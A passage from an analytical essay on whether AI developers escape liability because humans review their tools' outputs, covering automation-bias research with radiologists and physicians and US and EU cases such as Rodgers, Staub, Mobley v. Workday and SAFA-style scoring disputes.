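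The usual explanation is limited attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research from aviation, medicine and the military, as summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), traced both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate their attention. A radiologist with a long list of scans has a reason to look hardest where the tool seems least reliable. If the tool has been right for weeks, almost none of its drafts will seem to need that scrutiny. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call the result "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is warranted. Serious failures may be too rare to correct this gap.

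People who supervise a running system also get worse at noticing problems the longer they watch passively, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Htin's example is the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, malfunctioned, and the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disengaged, they could not recover.

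People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even when they are looking for them. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which 57 students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The experimenters told them what proportion was cancerous. When it was 10 per cent, the students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells on average, and they missed a smaller share as the proportion rose. Other researchers have found the same pattern, known as the prevalence effect, in radiology tasks and airport baggage screening.

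Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. If each person is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). This is lower than *p* when *p* is below one half, as it was for cancerous cells at 10 per cent prevalence, and majority votes in the experiment were indeed worse than individual judgments. A hospital with two reviewers would probably catch more bleeds if it investigated whenever either one objected, but it would also investigate more false alarms.

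A developer that improves its tool should not assume that reviewers will catch the same share of the remaining errors, because the prevalence effect may lower that share. Suppose the developer halves the scan tool's dangerous errors from 1,000 to 500 per 100,000 scans. If radiologists still catch 70 per cent, the number that reach patients falls from 300 to 150. But if the catch rate drops to 40 per cent because the errors are rarer, 300 still reach patients. The drop to 40 per cent is hypothetical, and the students were looking for diseased cells, not for a machine's mistakes.

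### Experiments with doctors

In the best-known early experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The product was fictitious, and a real tool with that error rate would soon lose its users' trust.

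Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that showing them a visual explanation did not remove the effect. *AI Consilium* (2026) discusses this study alongside later randomised trials with language models. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own view. But physicians and AI together did not reliably beat the AI alone. The physicians must therefore have missed some of the AI's errors, replaced some of its correct answers with wrong ones, or both.

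*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 that tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the others.

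These averages understate how much a wrong recommendation misled the people who read it, because half of the cases in the affected group contained no planted error and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations and could change their own answer. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, so the tool did far more good than harm. In the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and the tool was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times (64.6 per cent).

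That figure is higher than the catch rate because it leaves out decisions in which the physician and the tool were both wrong at first. The published counts imply 44 such decisions, none of which ended with the right answer. So the physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where the tool was wrong, a catch rate of 34 per cent. If radiologists did no better with the scan tool, about 660 wrong drafts would reach patients instead of 300.

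Biro and colleagues (2025) tested a task closer to approving drafts, in which primary care physicians reviewed AI-written replies to patients, some of which contained errors. According to epocrates, the physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 75 per cent of the physicians considered the drafts safe. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed the errors in two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. This figure may be higher than the share sent unedited because a physician can edit a draft and still leave the error in it.

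Most participants in these experiments were qualified doctors, and it is hard to believe that everyone who missed an error was careless. On Goldberg and Zipursky's account, that makes the developer more like the driver who left the wreck than like the party host, though the patient would still want evidence about radiologists and CT scans in particular.

### Where review worked

Some studies have found much higher catch rates. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues with 200 radiology reports that contained deliberate errors, such as confusing left and right. Senior radiologists found 89.3 per cent of the errors, and less senior doctors found 80.0 per cent. However, checking for errors was the whole task, and the errors were in the wording of the reports, so the test did not measure how well radiologists catch errors that proofreading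 can't reveal, such as a missed bleed.

*For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a study with similar success, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. But the scan tool's dangerous errors are omissions, which the paper warns may be particularly difficult to spot because the reviewer has to recognise that something is absent.

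Reviewers can also be more suspicious of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first reading by either AI or a human. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from AI. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as first reader, at 80.8 per cent against 85.0 per cent with a human, because the AI raised more false alarms at the setting used.

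The most favourable numbers come from a randomised trial of pathologists in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Accuracy got worse after AI assistance in 0.6 per cent of observations, and only 0.2 per cent met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. But these are shares of all observations, including the many where the AI was right. In the scan case, uncaught errors also affect only 0.3 per cent of scans, although radiologists miss 30 per cent of the tool's errors. A low rate of harm may be due to an accurate tool, a good reviewer or both, and only the catch rate measures the reviewer's contribution separately.

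Evidence from daily practice is harder to interpret. The survey *Ambient AI in primary care* included 141 British general practitioners who use AI to write up consultations, and 44 per cent of them said they find errors in 10 to 30 per cent of the documentation. Review clearly catches some errors, but the survey can't show how many it misses, because doctors can report only the errors they noticed.

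### Review under a doubled workload

Software companies keep detailed records of review, because programmers usually check each other's changes before adding them to a product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 programmers at a company that set out in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 it had roughly succeeded. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as much to check.

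The share of changes that the company later reversed fell slightly. After an AI-written change, programmers were also no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. A developer could fairly cite this as evidence that a heavy load does not always make review fail.

But people handled only part of the load. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed by automated AI tools rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. If quality held up, automated review may be the reason.

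A reversal rate is also a poor substitute for a catch rate. It misses faults that nobody has found, faults that programmers patch instead of undoing the change, and code that works but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality. Calculating a catch rate would also require knowing how many faults the AI-written changes contained, which nobody knows.

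Review has thinned at more than one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people typically reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early 2024 level on AI-assisted changes, and to 46 per cent on changes with no detected AI use.

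### What raises the catch rate, and who controls it

The deployer controls how much time reviewers have, through staffing and targets. None of the experiments above varied time alone, so its effect is uncertain, but checking a draft properly can take longer than a manager might expect. C4TBH reports that Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 messages between patients and doctors and found that editing an AI draft can take a physician longer than writing the reply from scratch. A hospital that bought the tool to save time would clearly be tempted not to allow for the extra time.

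The developer partly controls whether reviewers have independent information. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 decisions (92 per cent) when no citation seemed to support the tool's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8 per cent) when one did. The citations came from the same tool as the wrong answer, so they were not an independent check. People also defer to the machine more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

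Signals from outside the tool may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training reviewed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three families of language model. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial tested both additions together, so their separate effects are unknown. A developer could build both into its product.

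The deployer can also have the radiologist record a finding before seeing the tool's. Htin recommends a similar arrangement for judges who use risk scores in sentencing. This does not solve the problem by itself, because the dermatology physicians also answered first and many still abandoned correct answers.

The deployer decides whether reviewers may override the tool, though the developer's software can make overriding difficult. Participants in the experiments had the final say, so the results may overstate what reviewers achieve in workplaces where they need a supervisor's approval to disagree with the software. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

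Training reviewers on a tool's real errors requires both the hospital and the developer. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on an app where people label medical images and receive feedback on some of them. In the images that needed labelling, 20 per cent of the cells were cancerous. Participants missed fewer cancerous cells when half the cells they received feedback on were cancerous than when 20 per cent were. A hospital could likewise train its radiologists on a set with a high proportion of wrong drafts, but the developer probably has the best collection of its tool's mistakes. This practice is more specific than the general AI course that the physicians in Pakistan had taken, and the errors misled them despite that course.

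### Proving what the developer could foresee

The developer's own records are the most direct evidence of what it could foresee. In an American lawsuit, the patient can usually obtain internal test reports through pretrial discovery. A report that the scan tool misses small bleeds proves that the developer knew about this kind of error, but not that it knew radiologists would fail to catch it. If the developer also tested radiologists with the tool and recorded that they corrected 70 per cent of the wrong drafts, it knew that they missed the other 30 per cent.

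The review requirement is also evidence that the developer foresaw errors. A developer that tells a radiologist to check every draft can hardly claim it thought the drafts were always right, though it can still claim it expected the checks to catch the errors.

Negligence law also holds developers to what a reasonable developer should have known, so a developer cannot defend itself by saying it never looked at the research. An expert witness can tell the jury what researchers had published by the time the developer made the decision the patient challenges. A developer that sold a scan tool in 2015 could have read Parasuraman and Manzey's review, and one that sells the tool in late 2026 can also read the experiments with radiologists, dermatologists and primary care physicians.

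The developer may object that studies of mammograms, skin conditions or patient messages don't show how well reviewers catch errors on CT scans of the head. This is a good reason not to assume that radiologists catch 34 per cent of the scan tool's errors because dermatologists caught 34 per cent of another tool's. A court that weighs the burden of a precaution against the probability of harm needs better evidence. The objection is much weaker against foreseeability, which requires only that a reasonable developer would expect reviewers to miss some errors.

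A developer whose own trial found that radiologists catch 95 per cent of wrong drafts could argue that relying on them was reasonable, although the same trial would prove that it expected them to miss the other 5 per cent. A developer that never ran a trial cannot make that argument, but it also leaves the patient with less evidence to find in discovery. Rane thinks developers currently have too little reason to investigate how their systems fail. Rane wants regulators to require testing and disclosure, and courts to ask whether a developer investigated properly or was wilfully blind.

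## When the reviewer is the one who decides

A radiologist who checks the scan tool's draft determines whether the patient is bleeding, which is also what the draft reports. A decision-maker weighs the output together with other information to decide something the output doesn't settle. For example, a judge who receives a risk score has to decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and a manager who receives a ranked list of applicants has to decide whom to interview.

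Errors are harder to identify in this arrangement. Suppose a tool puts a defendant's risk of violent crime at 3 per cent. If that defendant then attacks somebody, the score was not necessarily wrong, because about 3 in every 100 defendants with that score are expected to commit a violent crime. A plaintiff would need evidence that the tool underestimates risk across many defendants, or that the developer built it badly. Factual cause is also harder to prove, because a judge might have released the defendant even after seeing a higher score, whereas in the scan case a correct draft would have led to treatment.

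Developers also have a stronger shield argument when the reviewer makes the decision. A radiologist who overlooks a bleed only fails to stop a harm already under way, and that failure rarely relieves the first wrongdoer of liability. A judge, by contrast, considers the evidence and signs an order without which the defendant would have stayed in jail. A developer can therefore argue that the judge's decision is a new cause of the harm, that the tool merely supplied information, and that liability should stop with the person who exercised independent judgment.

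### What "independent" has to mean

Formal authority to disagree is the weakest kind of independence. Almost every decision-maker has it, even those who never use it, so it is weak evidence of what caused a particular decision.

Other evidence helps more, because it gives the decision-maker a chance to notice that the output is wrong. But the evidence must bear on the error. If a risk score ignores gun charges, a judge can see the gun charge in the file and allow for it. If the software has matched the defendant with somebody else's criminal record, and the file repeats that record, the judge has no way to find the mistake, however much other information the file contains.

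In the strictest sense, a decision is independent if the decision-maker would have made it whatever the output was. Such a decision frees the developer from responsibility because the wrong output was not a factual cause of the harm, not because the decision is a superseding cause.

So the argument is weaker than it sounds. A decision influenced by the output is not wholly independent of it. Developers also sell these tools to influence decisions, so they can hardly call reliance on them unforeseeable. That mostly leaves cases where the decision-maker knows the output is wrong and acts on it anyway, which may be a superseding cause for the reasons Grady gives.

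### A risk score and a killing

At least one American court, the federal district court in New Jersey, has nevertheless accepted the argument. Judge Joseph Rodriguez did so in June 2019 in *Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation*. New Jersey had largely replaced money bail with a risk-based system from the start of 2017. It adopted the Public Safety Assessment, which the Arnold Foundation had developed. The tool uses nine factors from a defendant's court records to estimate the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit new crimes, including violent ones. A separate framework turns the scores into recommended conditions of release. The judge must consider the scores and the recommendation, along with much other information, but may reject the recommendation.

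On 5 April 2017 the state police arrested Jules Black, who had a previous felony conviction, for possessing a firearm. According to the complaint, a court released him the next day without money bail because his score was low. Three days later he allegedly murdered 26-year-old Christian Rodgers. Rodgers's mother, June, sued the foundation under New Jersey's product liability statute. She argued, among other things, that the tool was defective because it did not count firearm possession or sex crimes as signs of risk.

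Rodriguez dismissed the case on three grounds. First, the tool was not a product, because it was neither tangible nor similar enough to something tangible, and nobody distributed it commercially. Second, Rodriguez treated the tool's information and guidance as speech, which the First Amendment protects from tort liability. Third, Rodgers had not plausibly alleged proximate cause. Rodriguez wrote that the judge's discretion "in every case, creates an obstacle for finding proximate cause", because the tool informs the judge's decision and does not replace it.

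In its brief reasoning on proximate cause, the Rodriguez court did not consider whether a judge's reliance on a low score was foreseeable, although New Jersey law required judges to consider the score. If a judge's discretion were enough by itself to rule out proximate cause, no developer of a tool that advises judges could be a proximate cause of a bad decision, however careless the developer had been. The family could not have sued the judge instead, because American judges are immune from damages for their rulings.

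The result is easier to defend on the particular facts. Black was charged with firearm possession, so the judge who released him presumably knew what the score allegedly left out. Black's alleged crime was also a second intervening act, because it was deliberate. Rodriguez did not rely on the crime, but a court could reasonably have held that a murder was too remote from a fault in a scoring formula.

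On appeal, the federal Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit adopted only the ground that the tool was not a product under the New Jersey statute. Judge Krause (2020), writing for a panel of three in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, noted that Rodgers had not challenged the finding that nobody distributed the tool commercially, and held that an algorithm for estimating risk was not "remotely" analogous to tangible property. The panel cited free speech only as a reason to read "product" narrowly. It expressly did not consider proximate cause, and its opinion is not binding precedent even within the Third Circuit.

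A developer that cites *Rodgers* to argue that human discretion breaks the chain of causation is therefore relying on one trial judge's alternative holding. The holding is still attractive to developers. Arnold Ventures, the foundation's successor, quoted the line about the tool not supplanting judicial decision making in its announcement of the trial ruling, *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019).

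### Is a score a product, or speech?

The product and speech grounds would help a developer even if no human intervened between the output and the harm. They come mainly from a group of cases about books. Bexis (2023), a blogger who writes from the defence side of product liability, describes *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) as the most widely followed decision. The federal Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher of an encyclopedia of mushrooms strictly liable after two mushroom pickers relied on the book and became seriously ill. The argument is that authors would be afraid to publish if they had to pay for every harmful mistake, however careful they had been.

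*Winter* helps software developers less than this summary suggests. The court distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. The scan tool is more like the compass than the encyclopedia, because a hospital buys it to take a measurement rather than for its ideas.

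Courts have recently tended to look at the part of the software that a plaintiff complains about. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a survey for lawyers, describes decisions that separate a system's design from the content it expresses, as the court did in the Character Technologies case. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, a federal court let a product claim against Lyft go ahead after citing a ruling that Uber's app was designed and distributed sufficiently like a tangible product. In *Bogard v. TikTok* (2025), however, a magistrate judge dismissed parents' claims against TikTok and YouTube, ruling that product liability law does not cover the platforms' content moderation processes, as the law firm Dechert explains.

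A wrong "no bleed" draft is hard to place on either side of this line. The developer would call it content because it consists of words. The patient would reply that the words are wrong because the tool cannot detect small bleeds, which is a fault in how the tool works. The patient has the better argument, since nobody wants to suppress the opinion that a particular patient is not bleeding. A risk score that a charity gives to courts, with a published list of factors, is closer to advice.

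Rodriguez's reasoning about speech also went further than the Restatement comment cited to support it. That comment concerns strict liability for spreading information, and does not establish that spreading information carelessly is immune from every tort claim. This did not affect the outcome in *Rodgers*, because New Jersey's statute absorbs other claims for harm caused by a product, and the plaintiff did not dispute that her remaining claims depended on the product claim. In a state without such a statute, a plaintiff who loses the argument about products may still be able to sue for negligence.

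### The supervisor's report

Eight years before *Rodgers*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a very similar causal argument in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a technician at Proctor Hospital in Illinois and a member of the Army Reserve. According to his evidence, his two supervisors resented the time he spent on military duty. One disciplined him under a rule that did not exist, and the other later falsely reported that he had broken the resulting order. Linda Buck, the head of human resources, relied on that report, looked through his personnel file and fired him. Nobody claimed that Buck was hostile to the military.

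A federal statute forbids employers to fire people because of their military service. The jury awarded Staub $57,640, but an appeal court overturned the award because Buck had done some investigating of her own beyond reading the supervisors' reports. The court thought a biased report counted against the employer only if the decision-maker had relied on it blindly.

The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Scalia called it "axiomatic" in tort law that a decision-maker's exercise of judgment does not prevent an earlier person's act from being a proximate cause. Buck's judgment was also a proximate cause, but it was not a superseding cause, which must be a "cause of independent origin that was not foreseeable". Scalia also pointed out that, under the hospital's argument, an employer could escape liability for whatever biased supervisors had put in an employee's file by isolating one official from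 everybody else and telling that official to read the file before firing anyone. A developer that relies on a review requirement asks for much the same protection.

The employer would still not be liable if it could prove that the decision-maker's investigation found reasons for the dismissal unrelated to the biased report. But if the investigation took the report into account without establishing that the dismissal was entirely justified on other grounds, the report could remain a cause. This test is close to the strictest sense of independence.

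Developers have two good reasons to say that *Staub* does not apply to them. The supervisors and Buck worked for the same hospital, the only defendant, whereas a developer and a judge do not share an employer. More importantly, the Court limited its ruling to supervisors who intended the dismissal, and said that a merely foreseeable dismissal would not be enough. Developers almost never intend the harm their tools' errors lead to.

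The intent requirement in *Staub*, however, comes mainly from the statute, which required a discriminatory motive. A negligence claim requires no such motive. Courts do hold people liable more readily for results they intended than for results they risked, so a court need not extend *Staub* to a careless developer. But Scalia presented the point about judgment as a general rule of tort law, and nothing in *Rodgers* answers it.

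### Lenders who draw strongly on a score

European data protection law reaches a similar result through the question of who made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused one woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain its score and delete some of her data. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

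In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank would refuse a consumer loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the borrower could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

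The Court considered how people use a score in practice, so formal authority to disagree would not protect an agency whose customers hardly ever disagree. The ruling concerns which duties apply under the GDPR. It does not make SCHUFA liable for every mistaken refusal, and a borrower who wants compensation must still prove a breach, damage and a causal link between them. The Court also set no percentage at which reliance counts as strong.

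### Screening tools and discrimination law

American plaintiffs have had some success against developers whose tools screen people for jobs and homes, usually without relying on tort law. Most of their claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, whether or not anybody intended it. The plaintiff must prove that the practice caused the disparity, but not that the developer was careless.

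Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software, and every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. When he sued Workday, it argued that it only sold software and was not his employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed his disparate-impact claims to continue, because the federal discrimination statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that companies delegated part of their hiring, including rejecting candidates, to Workday.

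Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discards everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the choice. Lin also considered a developer that knowingly sold employers a tool that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges, when the employers didn't know it did this. Without liability for agents, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. The European judges had worried about a similar gap. But Lin dismissed the claim that Workday itself had discriminated intentionally, since knowing about a tool's effects is not the same as intending them, though in a negligence case such knowledge would be some of the plaintiff's best evidence.

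Workday then argued that its software did not make recommendations at all, because it could not reject anyone without some participation by the employer. One of its tools rates the match between an applicant's skills and a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and employers can ignore the rating or switch the tool off. In a further order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Lin answered that taking part in a decision covers more than rejecting people automatically. Lin allowed applicants over forty to seek to pursue their age claims together, however much weight particular employers gave to the ratings.

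That order concerned only whether the applicants' claims were similar enough to proceed as a group. It also relied on an injury that tort law seldom recognises, the loss of a chance to compete on equal terms. An applicant who wants a court to stop the practice need not prove that a fair rating would have led to a job. Lin acknowledged that individual qualifications could matter for damages. The employer's own judgment is likely to become important again on that question.

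The case was still undecided in the summer of 2026. In March, Lin held that the federal age discrimination statute protects job applicants as well as employees from disparate impact (HR Dive, 2026). In June, Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination statute. Workday had argued that its liability must depend on its customers' (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Lin disagreed because the state statute makes an agent directly liable for its own part in hiring. On 6 July, Lin refused Workday permission for an early appeal on the age claims (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). No court has found that the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does and says its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else" (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias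 in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

The plaintiffs have also had trouble getting evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results, so attorney-client privilege protected it. A developer of a medical tool could try to keep its error tests secret the same way, which would make it harder for an injured patient to prove what the developer foresaw.

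Two housing cases rest on the Fair Housing Act, a federal law that prohibits making a home unavailable because of race and certain other characteristics. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, Mary Louis and other applicants who paid part of their rent with public housing vouchers challenged SafeRent's tenant score. They alleged it relied on credit history, ignored the value of the vouchers and so disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 a federal judge in Massachusetts let the main claims continue. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting liability and accepted five years of limits on how it scores voucher holders. A judge approved the settlement in November 2024, so no trial will test the argument that landlords made the decisions.

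CoreLogic had more success with that argument. Carmen Arroyo wanted her disabled son to move into her flat in Connecticut, and the property manager refused after CoreLogic's software reported a disqualifying criminal record. The record was a shoplifting charge that prosecutors had later dropped. An early ruling let the housing claims go ahead, but after a trial in 2023 the judge rejected them, largely because the property manager had chosen which records would disqualify an applicant and had made the decision itself. The plaintiffs appealed, so that ruling may be overturned.

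In both housing cases, a human made the decision, at least formally. The more important difference was probably who set the standard. SafeRent allegedly chose the factors and their weights, and landlords saw a number. CoreLogic's customer set the filter, which made CoreLogic more like Lin's spreadsheet maker. The comparison is imperfect because only one case settled before trial, but it suggests that who set the standard is a better thing for courts to consider than who had the final say.

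These cases cannot be applied directly to a negligence claim, because Workday's liability would depend on the definition of "employer" and SafeRent's on the wording of a housing statute. In April 2025 President Trump also directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact, the theory behind these cases, to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, although private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue.

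### Ninety-eight times in a hundred

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a tool that estimates each patient's risk of becoming dangerously ill at home and recommends admission or discharge. A doctor examines the patient, reads the test results and is free to disagree. Over a year, the doctors follow the recommendation 98% of the time. The developer knows from its own tests that the tool underestimates the risk for people with kidney disease. One such patient receives a low risk estimate, goes home and dies, and the family sues the developer for negligence.

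The developer's best argument is that doctors can agree with the tool without depending on it. Most emergency patients are clearly well enough to go home or clearly not, so a good doctor and a good tool should agree nearly always. If doctors who agreed with the tool for 980 of every 1,000 patients would have made the same choice for 950 of them without seeing its recommendation, the tool may have changed as few as 30 decisions. This doctor also knew about the kidney disease, had evidence that the tool lacked, and had a professional duty to the patient to use it. On that view, the doctor exercised real judgment and happened to share the opinion that the developer offered.

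The family can reply that the doctors rarely used their discretion to correct the tool's mistakes. Suppose the tool is wrong about 40 of the 1,000 patients. The doctors depart from it 20 times. If every departure corrects an error, they catch 50 per cent of the errors, but if the departures are unrelated to the errors, they correct fewer than one on average. The family would add that the developer sold the tool to guide this decision, and that under the tort rule in *Staub* the doctor's judgment does not automatically stop the developer from being a proximate cause.

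Neither side can win with the figure of 98 per cent alone. The family needs to know how doctors treated similar patients before the hospital bought the tool, or on days when it was out of service. Suppose they used to send home 20 of every 100 comparable patients with kidney disease and now send home 70. If the patients and the hospital's other practices have not changed, at least 50 of those 70 would previously have stayed in hospital. The low score then more likely than not changed the decision for this patient, and the doctor's freedom to ignore it should not protect the developer from liability. If doctors already sent home about 70 without the tool, the score probably did not change the decision, and the developer should win.

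## Telling expert users to check the output

A developer may also deny that it did anything wrong. It may argue that, although it knew its tool misses small bleeds, it met its legal duty by telling a competent professional to check every draft. If so, it does not matter whether the radiologist's lapse was a superseding cause.

The argument is based on two rules about warnings, one for doctors and one for expert buyers. Courts developed both for failure-to-warn claims, in which the plaintiff alleges that a product was dangerous because its maker did not disclose a risk. A developer who relies on these rules therefore has to show that its warning was adequate, and may still have to defend the tool's design.

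### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

Manufacturers normally have to warn the people who use their products. For prescription drugs and many medical devices, the learned intermediary rule lets the manufacturer meet this duty by adequately warning the physician, who must then tell the patient whatever matters to the choice of treatment. If the physician fails to do so, the patient can sue the physician but not the manufacturer.

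Writing for the Supreme Court of California in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, Justice Groban (2024) explained why the maker warns the physician rather than the patient. Patients usually cannot evaluate highly technical information, and a bare list of risks might frighten them out of life-saving treatment. A physician can weigh the risks against the patient's needs. The maker need not mention remote or speculative risks, or risks that doctors already know. But the rule "does not create an immunity". If the maker's warning to the physician is inadequate, the patient can sue the maker for negligence or in strict liability.

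Michelle Himes's doctor gave her electroconvulsive therapy 26 times for severe depression that at least nine drugs had failed to relieve. She alleged that Somatics's device caused permanent brain damage and memory loss, and that the company had not told her doctor of the risk. The doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment anyway, and Somatics argued that this defeated her claim. The court held that Himes could still prove causation by showing that the doctor would have passed a stronger warning on to her, and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment against his advice.

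This rule fits drugs better than it fits the scan tool. A patient can decide whether to risk memory loss for relief from depression, but the patient in the scan case makes no decision about the tool and may not know that the hospital uses one. That patient would instead have to show that a better warning would have made the radiologist look harder. For example, the developer might have disclosed only that "errors may occur" when its tests had shown which bleeds the tool misses.

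The radiologist also has a different job from Himes's doctor. A doctor who learns that a treatment can damage memory tells the patient and helps them choose, while a radiologist who learns that the tool misses small bleeds is supposed to find the bleeds it misses. The learned intermediary rule lets a maker rely on doctors to explain a risk, but it was not made to settle whether a maker may rely on them to remove a risk.

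Somatics's lawyer claimed that Himes's doctor had never read anything the company sent him, so no warning could have made a difference. Groban, writing for the court, left open whether that would break the chain of causation. The question will matter for software because a hospital's purchasing department may accept a tool's terms and file its manual without any radiologist seeing either. If a court accepted Somatics's argument, a developer could benefit from having put its warning where nobody would read it, unless the patient could show that a notice on the screen would have worked.

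Defence lawyers still plan to use the rule. One at the firm Goldberg Segalla calls it a central tool for defending makers in AI misdiagnosis cases. Another expects such cases to combine malpractice claims against doctors with product claims against makers, so that "each defendant points at the other" while the jury grows more sympathetic to the patient.

### Relying on a buyer who already knows

Under the sophisticated user rule, a maker need not warn trained people about dangers they know, or should know, from their training. California adopted the rule in a 2008 case about a certified air-conditioning technician who heated pipes containing leftover refrigerant, which gave off a harmful gas. It made no difference whether this technician knew of the danger, because technicians with that training generally did.

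A developer could say the same of radiologists, who all know that small bleeds are easy to miss. But knowing this is different from knowing that a particular tool tends to label them "no bleed". The California Supreme Court relied partly on a similar distinction in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016).

In the 1970s Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the country's largest maker of asbestos products. William Webb, a warehouseman, handled pipe that contained traces of crocidolite and later developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Special Electric argued that it did not need to warn a company that knew so much about asbestos.

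The court adopted a related rule for cases in which an expert buyer stands between the supplier and the person at risk. The supplier must prove that it either warned the buyer adequately or knew that the buyer was, or should have been, aware of the specific danger. It must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would later encounter the product.

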